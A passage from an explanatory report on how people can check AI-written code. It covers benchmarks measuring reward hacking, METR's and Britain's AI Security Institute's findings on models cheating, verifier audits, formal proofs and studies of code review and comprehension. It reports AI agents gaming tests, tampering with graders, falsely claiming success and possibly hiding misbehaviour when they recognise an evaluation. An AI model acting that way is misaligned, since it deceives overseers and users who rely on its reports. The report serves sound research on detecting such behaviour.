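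This could equally be called an oversight or reward hacking in the broad sense, because development stopped at what the tests covered. The example also casts doubt on the claim that SpecBench's hidden tests only combine features from the visible ones. Of the 299 hidden tests for the compiler, 61 check that it rejects invalid code, which is a separate requirement.

Autonomous agents on the same compiler task had a median gap of 55 points, compared with 14.5 for the supervised compiler. Optimising against the visible tests might explain the difference, but the supervised compiler was also a much larger effort. A better experiment would give some agents the specification without the visible tests. If their programs did just as well on the hidden tests, optimising against the visible tests would not be what lowered the other agents' hidden-test scores.

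Adding more visible tests affected the gap differently across tasks. When the database agents could see tests that combined features, their gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so they had been able to do the work but hadn't known to do it. On the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agents couldn't satisfy all the new tests at once. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed.

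Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, measured how often a gap between visible and hidden test results comes from an honest mistake. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems with most of the tests, and held back up to ten tests per problem. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The researchers read these and classified seven as reward hacking and three as rough rules that worked only for some inputs. The other four, which hidden tests alone would have wrongly flagged as reward hacking, were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

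The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's rough rules passed every visible and hidden test on a problem whose tests were too weak. An AI judge, GPT-5, did better at identifying reward hacking on the problems with sound tests, with one false alarm and no known misses. But the researchers compared judges on a set with only 12 confirmed cases, and contest solutions are much shorter than real software.

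SpecBench's gap is therefore best read as measuring how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality. Anyone deciding whether to use the program needs to know the size of that overstatement, whatever its cause, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Better tests can guide an agent that is trying to do the job, but an agent that memorises answers can also memorise the answers to the new tests.

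### When do agents take shortcuts?

*EVILGENIE* also suggests that faulty tests encourage reward hacking. Nine of its problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. All three agents cheated far more often on these problems, although nine are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

| Agent | Reward hacking on 145 sound problems | Rough rules on 145 sound problems | Reward hacking on 9 faulty problems |
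|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

Gabor and colleagues point out that some of this behaviour is debatable, since an agent may have solved the problem as stated and then adapted its answer to a bad test. In training, though, faulty tests could do lasting harm. If a task's tests reject every honest solution, only attempts that get around the tests earn a reward. False rejections can therefore teach a model to cheat, as false acceptances can, even though they seem harmless by comparison.

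*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents tasks that they can complete honestly but that also offer shortcuts. The tasks involve processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Because an agent can reach the right answer by taking a shortcut, the benchmark records separately whether the result is correct and whether the agent took one.

Each task has a standard version and a hard version that takes more work to solve honestly but offers the same shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 12 actions on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the hard version. The table gives the percentages for six of them.

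| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing individually. The samples are generally small, and some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile with them. For example, the paper reports a rate of 0.4% for one model on one type of task, which would require more than 200 observations, but its description suggests there were far fewer. The consistent direction across 13 models is better evidence than any single percentage.

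Shortcuts also became more common when several steps depended on one another, and rose sharply at chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the benchmark grades against criteria the agent can't check for itself. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't tell whether honest work will succeed.

Training may also affect how often models take shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Their training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

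Restricting the agents' access to files, verifying each step and checking the results more strictly cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so most of the shortcuts had been unnecessary. Thaman expects these measures to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

Asking agents for valid results seems to help much less. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompting the agents to produce valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and they often submitted work they had recognised as invalid. The rate is high because the shortcuts were planted deliberately, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

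### How cheating changes a measurement

In tests of what AI systems can do, cheating matters most on the longest tasks, which are scarce. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agent cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. If a system appeared to succeed on half of such tasks but cheated in 16% of those successes, its real success rate would be 42%.

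METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the effect can be. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Agents in several of these studies have also interfered with the systems that grade them. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

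| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

All three ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated are unsatisfactory. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the affected runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

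METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and the two highest are far above 16 hours, the limit up to which it trusts this set of tasks. Cheating had made an expensive capability test too ambiguous to show on its own whether the model was far ahead of its competitors. METR relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that it probably wasn't.

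Detecting cheating is laborious. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how researchers looked for it in OpenAI's o3. On open-ended tasks, they first inspected unusually high scores. Where these turned out to involve cheating, they read every run of that type of task and found many more attempts, most of which had failed and so did not show up in the scores. On pass-or-fail tasks, no score stands out, so they had another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, which people then had to sort out.

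### Do newer models cheat less?

Newer models often cheat less on a fixed set of tasks. Gabor and colleagues found that reward hacking declined across successive reasoning models from Anthropic. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took shortcuts 3.9% of the time on standard tasks, and its successors Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

Other developers' models don't show the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts more often than the older o1, and o4-mini did so more often than o3-mini. *EVILGENIE* found no significant trend over time across all the models it tested.

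Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether models follow the rules in cybersecurity exercises, where they have to find hidden strings of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 |
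| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the others come from similar numbers of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The institute (AISI) concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is. That is moderately encouraging, because it means more capable models needn't cheat more.

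Even if each new model cheats less on any given task, the overall rate of cheating can rise because people give it harder work. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and a tenth of its tasks are hard. It cheats 1.9% of the time overall. Its successor is half as likely to cheat on either kind, but users trust it with more, so half of its tasks are hard and it cheats 2.75% of the time. Gabor and colleagues warn that the decline in reward hacking they observed might mean that it has moved to harder tasks, which their benchmark doesn't include.

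The evidence that difficulty encourages cheating seems stronger than the evidence that newer models have overcome this tendency. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, every model cheated more on the hard versions, and METR found frequent cheating among successful runs on its longest tasks. No study has followed several generations of models while giving each one tasks equally hard for it, which would separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of newer models.

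A falling rate of detected cheating could also mean that models are getting better at hiding it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch more serious problems. It would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Researchers can test a detector by planting opportunities to cheat and checking whether it catches models that take them. But METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use.

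## What must people still check or understand for themselves?

People who can't read all the code that AI systems write can still check the automated verifier used to grade it. One verifier may grade thousands of attempts, so an hour spent finding a fault in it can be far more useful than an hour reading a single attempt. But anyone who relies on a verifier in this way needs some means of testing it.

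### Testing the verifier

Yin and colleagues needed a way to test verifiers before they could build VerifierBench, because they planned to judge model-written verifiers against the ones that came with existing benchmarks. Their audit, Verifier4Verifier, applies six checks to a verifier and a set of *cases*, which are attempts already labeled correct or wrong.

Take a small verifier for the median function from the first section. It tries an odd-length list, an even-length list and an empty list. There are five cases: the reference solution, a correct program written differently, a program that forgets to sort, a program that returns the upper middle value for even-length lists, and a program that returns 0 for an empty list instead of raising an error. The checks work like this:

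1. **Replay.** Run the verifier on all five cases and compare its verdicts with the labels. If its test lists happen to be in order already, it will pass the program that forgets to sort. A person then goes back to the issue to decide whether the verdict or the label is wrong.
2. **Repeatability.** Reset everything and run the verifier again. The verdicts must not change. A verifier that tried random lists might catch the even-length fault on one run and miss it on the next.
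3. **Provenance.** Record which version of the verifier and of the case produced each verdict. Otherwise, a pass from before someone added the even-length test could still count.
4. **Consistent labels.** Two cases that look identical to the verifier must not have opposite labels. Suppose someone labels a program wrong because it uses a forbidden library, although it always returns the right value. A verifier that sees only returned values can't tell it from a correct program.
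5. **Trivial baselines.** Swap in a verifier that accepts everything, then one that rejects everything, then one that accepts only the reference solution. The cases must expose all of them. Only the second correct program can expose the last one.
6. **Mutation testing.** Damage the verifier on purpose, for example by deleting its even-length test, and run the cases again. At least one verdict must change. Here the program that returns the upper middle value would start to pass. Without that program among the cases, nobody would notice if the even-length test stopped working.

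The audit led Yin and colleagues to drop 45 of their 267 initial tasks (17%), including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. For 35 of those 37, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Of the other two, one had a verifier that classified a web page as harmless when the browser failed to start, and the other had a verifier that gave opposite results for the same program. Five tasks from a second benchmark had answer keys that contradicted the rules about optional arguments. The last three, from SWE-bench, had faults in how the grader read its results. One of these faults gave full credit when there were no tests to count, so a patch that did nothing could pass.

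These verifiers came from published, widely used benchmarks. Where they counted skipped tests as passes, an agent that found a way to get tests skipped could have passed the tasks without doing the work. The faults don't prove that published scores are badly wrong, since counting skipped tests as passes changes a verdict only when a test is skipped.

### Faults that these checks can't reveal

All six checks depend on the cases, whose author may share the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the author thinks the median of an even-length list is the upper middle value. They label the faulty program correct, the verifier accepts it, and replay shows perfect agreement. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between labels and verdicts doesn't show that either is right.

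Mutation testing can only damage existing tests, so it can't reveal a missing one. For example, a median function in Python can sort a copy of the list or the original. Sorting the original returns the right number but also rearranges the caller's data, which could cause trouble elsewhere in the program. If neither the verifier nor the test cases cover this, mutation testing has no relevant check to delete and no verdict that could change.

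A person has to read the task description and the verifier side by side, as engineers did in OpenAI's benchmark audits. This takes expertise but is needed only once per verifier.

### How many verdicts should an expert check?

An expert can also grade a random sample of attempts and compare the results with the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier is wrong on a share *p* of attempts, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that one can't rule out with 95% confidence:

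highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Verdicts checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Expert time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 30 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours |

Checking a modest sample of verdicts is enough to rule out a bad verifier, but showing that a verifier is very good takes an expert about nine months of full-time work. A single error also weakens the result considerably. If an expert finds one mistake in 60 verdicts, the verifier's highest plausible error rate rises to about 7.7%.

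People should check a sample of the verdicts that matter to them. Someone who ships whatever passes cares about bad work being accepted. If only a tenth of attempts pass, a random sample of 60 attempts will include about six passes, and finding all six correct would still be compatible with 39% of accepted work being wrong. Sampling 60 passes would be better. Likewise, if 2% of changes affect who can log in, a random sample of 60 changes has a 30% chance of containing none of them, so these changes need their own sample.

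The calculation assumes the expert is always right. If the expert notices only half of the verifier's errors, finding none in 60 verdicts rules out only error rates above 9.7%, rather than those above 4.9%. Experts are most likely to miss errors in the hardest work.

A bound on the verifier's error rate, estimated from a sample, assumes that future work will resemble that sample. If the model changes, the tasks get harder, or a model is trained against the verifier, the expert needs to check a fresh sample. Even a sound bound may be too high for the volume of work, since an error rate of 0.1% would let through 100 faulty changes for every 100,000 accepted.

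### What a proof settles

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its formal specification for every permitted input, whereas tests and samples always leave some inputs untried. A person or a model writes the specification, the program, and the proof, and a proof checker then checks each step of the proof. If the checker is sound, nobody has to read the proof or trust its author.

What remains is to make sure that the specification describes what people want. Suppose that a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order:

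for every position *i* except the last, output[*i*] ≤ output[*i* + 1]

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no neighbouring values to be out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't solve the problem, because the program could return a list of zeros. The specification also has to require that every value appear as often in the output as in the input.

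Only a program that really sorts can meet the whole specification, but it might still be too slow to be useful. It could try every possible order until it found the right one, and a list of 20 different items has about 2.4 quintillion orders. The specification also doesn't settle whether a name that begins with É belongs next to E or after Z.

A sensible specification can allow the wrong behaviour too. Under one textbook definition, a median is any value for which at least half of the list is no larger and at least half is no smaller. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the value 3 qualifies, as do 2 and 2.5. The faulty function from the first section could therefore come with a valid proof of correctness, even though the result requested in the issue was 2.5.

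AI systems have become fairly good at meeting formal specifications. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications written in Dafny, 44% of those in Verus (which verifies programs in Rust) and 27% of those in Lean. The three sets contained different problems, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages. The researchers supplied the specifications, so the results don't show whether models can turn a vague request into the right specification.

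A specification can be much shorter than the program that meets it, which makes it easier for a person to check. A specification for sorting has two conditions, whereas a fast sorting program may have dozens of lines. The difference is smaller for a payroll system, because its specification would have to include every tax rule and exception.

### Do people need to read the code?

Some developers have stopped reading most of their code, even without proofs that it is correct. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says that on some days he manages tens of thousands of AI agents at once (Fortune, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*, 2026). If 10,000 agents each produced one change a day and each change took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take more than 200 people working full time.

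Rentier Digital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* (2026) summarises five steps of AI adoption that Cherny described in July 2026. At step 0, AI does nothing important. At step 1, a developer works alongside one agent, and at step 2 with about five to ten. At step 3, agents review each other's work and the developer handles exceptions. At step 4, the developer directs more than a thousand agents and judges the outcomes without reading the changes. Each step adds safeguards, such as automated review and separate working copies that stop one agent's mistakes from spreading. Cherny put Anthropic at step 3 and himself at step 4.

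People who work this way spend their time on what surrounds the code. When an agent makes a mistake, they try to work out what information it lacked and provide it for the next attempt. They also give agents ways to test their own work from start to finish. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* similarly describes a shift from developers verifying the work themselves to relying on evidence the agent produces, including passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a result.

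Programmers have given up reading code before. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, give the example of FORTRAN, a language from the 1950s that replaced much hand-written machine code with automatic translation. As programs grew, checking every translated instruction became less practical. Programmers came to rely on standard test suites for compilers (the programs that do the translating), proofs that compilers are correct, and comparisons of several compilers on random programs. Few programmers today read the machine code that their compilers produce.

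Ferris and Bonilla warn that the comparison between coding agents and compilers has limits. A compiler translates a language with exact rules, so two correct compilers should produce programs that behave the same way. A coding agent has to guess what an incomplete request means, so two good agents can interpret the same English sentence differently, and comparing their programs doesn't show which one the user wanted. An agent also works in an environment that changes, and it may alter its own tests.

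### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Critics of Cherny's approach argue that deciding whether code matches what someone intended is a matter of judgement. They draw on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks made by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a *crisp* task as one with clear criteria for success, on which experts reliably agree, and a *fuzzy* task as one without clear criteria, where reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

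Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute give writing code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task. But it seems crisp mainly because the code resembles a solution to a programming contest, and experiments usually lack the tests that a contest uses to settle whether the code is right. Suppose an agent writes code to measure how well a new method classifies documents, and by mistake a fifth of the test documents also appear in the training data. If the method gets 70% of new documents right and has memorised the repeated ones, the program will run without errors and report 76% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100), a score that doesn't look suspicious.

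Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that apparently crisp tasks contain many judgement calls about details. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* argues that whenever a model writes a new codebase, it makes dozens of fuzzy decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. These decisions are spread throughout the work, so a person can't check only the fuzzy part.

People don't necessarily have to read code just because judging it is fuzzy, meaning that exact criteria are hard to write down. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise from those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy, but people do it well. They may also be good at judging whether a web page does what they wanted by using it. The dispute is therefore about which kinds of mistake show up in the code's results, and which of the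 others someone would catch by reading the code.

### Do mistakes show up in the results?

Cherny's approach depends on mistakes being found soon enough to correct. Ferris and Bonilla's case study shows how this worked for the operator of a healthcare practice who had no formal training in software and couldn't have read the code. She used coding agents to build a platform for the practice's scheduling, payroll and note-taking. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of records.

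The operator approved a plan for each new feature before an agent wrote the code. The code then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a second agent that hadn't seen the first agent's conversation. After that, she tried the feature herself on a private copy of the platform. Nothing went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to real data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies for independent recommendations.

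She also told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and she had faults deliberately recreated to confirm that her tests caught them. This is the idea behind mutation testing, although here the faults are put in the program and not the verifier. When Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with 84 items from established security guidance, the checks covered 69 of them (82%). This is impressive for someone with no training, but having a check for a risk doesn't show that the check works, or that the platform is secure.

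Trying out features worked well for anything that she could see. The clearest failures involved things that she couldn't:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 100 checks should run, 90 report back and 88 pass, such a report shows 98% when the true figure is 88%.
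- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The misleading pass rate closely resembles the Terminal-Bench fault that Yin and colleagues found, in which skipped tests counted as passes. In both cases, missing results made the software look better than it was. A person can guard against this without reading code by comparing the number of results with the number of checks that should have run. The backup monitors needed a different remedy because only restoring a backup shows that it is usable.

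Ferris and Bonilla conclude that the operator didn't need to understand every programming decision, but she did need to know what each check had observed, what conclusions its result could support and what would happen next. The failed repair did so much harm because the monitor could act on its own mistaken result. If it could only have alerted her, the mistake would have caused only a false alarm.

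The study describes a single case, and the operator helped create the process. Nobody measured whether the process reduced defects or compared the platform with one whose code an engineer had read. The second agent was from the same model family as the first, so the two may have missed the same faults.

The case nevertheless suggests that people can leave code unread and learn from its results when failures appear quickly and do little harm. A broken scheduling page annoys someone the same day, and the agent can fix it, whereas a broken backup stays hidden until the data is lost. Whether software meets these conditions depends more on what it does than on how difficult it was to write.

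Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in AI safety research are harder to catch than in most fields, where later experiments or real-world use expose them. Researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful AI system is dangerous by releasing it and watching what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. If faulty code makes the system look safer than it is, the first clear sign of the mistake could be a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls such work "unsafe to verify".

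*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic, arguing that much of this research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that conceptual research is more of a concern. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that this record depends on being able to test ideas. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible substance carried light, until experiments undermined the idea, and fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, have corrected their mistakes less reliably. Repeating a safety experiment may be easy, but it doesn't show whether the result carries over to a more capable system.

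This already matters because Claude Code was writing almost all of the research code by January 2026, as Leike reported that month in *Alignment is not solved*. At the beginning of 2025, people were still writing most research code by hand.

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for visible results. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that exaggerate their achievements, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This mostly happens on larger or harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the AI companies for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but nobody can tell in advance whether a new and difficult task is impossible.

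### Does reading reveal the mistakes?

The case for having people keep reading code depends on their noticing what the tests miss, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Human reviewers caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and the overloaded reviewers in a study by He and colleagues increasingly approved changes without commenting. A rule that someone must read every change may therefore lead people to approve changes without reading them closely.

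The better reason for people to read the code is that their review provides evidence from outside the system. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* points out that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI tool for code, so the tool usually writes both and may build the same misunderstanding into each. Developers then have to check both the tests and the code against what they wanted. Someone who knows an experiment's purpose might notice that its test documents also appear in the training data, even if a model is better at finding ordinary bugs.

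People can check a program usefully without reading all of it. For example, a researcher could read the 50 lines that split the data and calculate the score, and leave the 2,000 lines that draw charts to automated checks. But someone has to understand the whole program well enough to know which 50 lines matter.

### What happens to understanding

People may lose that understanding when agents write their code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

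The students had 50 minutes, and nobody told them what would follow. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Some questions tested whether they could recognise parts of the code, and others tested whether they knew what a snippet did or how changing it would affect the game. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add three features, with only the chatbot to help.

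Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they understood them less well. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. In both groups, stronger programmers understood their code better. But among students who used the agent, weaker and stronger programmers produced equally accurate games, so a manager or teacher couldn't tell from the game who understood the code.

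The results for the second task are less clear. The students who had used the agent did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from better code. After adjusting for the accuracy of the first game, Balepur and colleagues found that these students did worse. But the agent affected that accuracy. Students who built an equally good game without the agent may have been unusually able or persistent in ways that a short quiz about web programming didn't capture, which could explain some of the reversal.

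The comprehension gap appeared on three of the four types of question, but not on questions about how the game would behave if the code changed. Those questions are arguably the closest to what a supervisor needs to know. Forgetting a function's name matters less, since a reviewer can look at the code.

The study offers some evidence of over-reliance, which means accepting automated work more readily than its accuracy justifies. Students who pasted the task description into the agent or accepted its edits automatically tended to understand their code less. These habits may not have caused the poor understanding, because students less interested in the task may have been more likely to adopt them. The students recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

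Experience with a good agent could make over-reliance worse. A developer who has accepted 50 changes in a row without noticing a problem may feel safe, but even 50 correct changes are compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. The developer has even less reason for confidence if some of the changes had hidden faults, like the useless backups.

The people who gain most from agents may also be the least able to check their work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing AI-written code. But agents can also help people understand code. In Anthropic's study of its own engineers and researchers, their most common uses of Claude were fixing errors and learning about the codebase. The company still questioned how its staff would maintain their technical expertise.

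Balepur and colleagues suggest designing agents that discourage low-effort requests, write simpler code and keep users actively involved. These changes would presumably sacrifice some of the speed that users like. It's unclear how much a better understanding of the code would improve supervision, because the study tested whether students could explain and extend their code, not whether they could find faults in it. Researchers could test this directly by planting faults in the finished games and comparing how many each group found.
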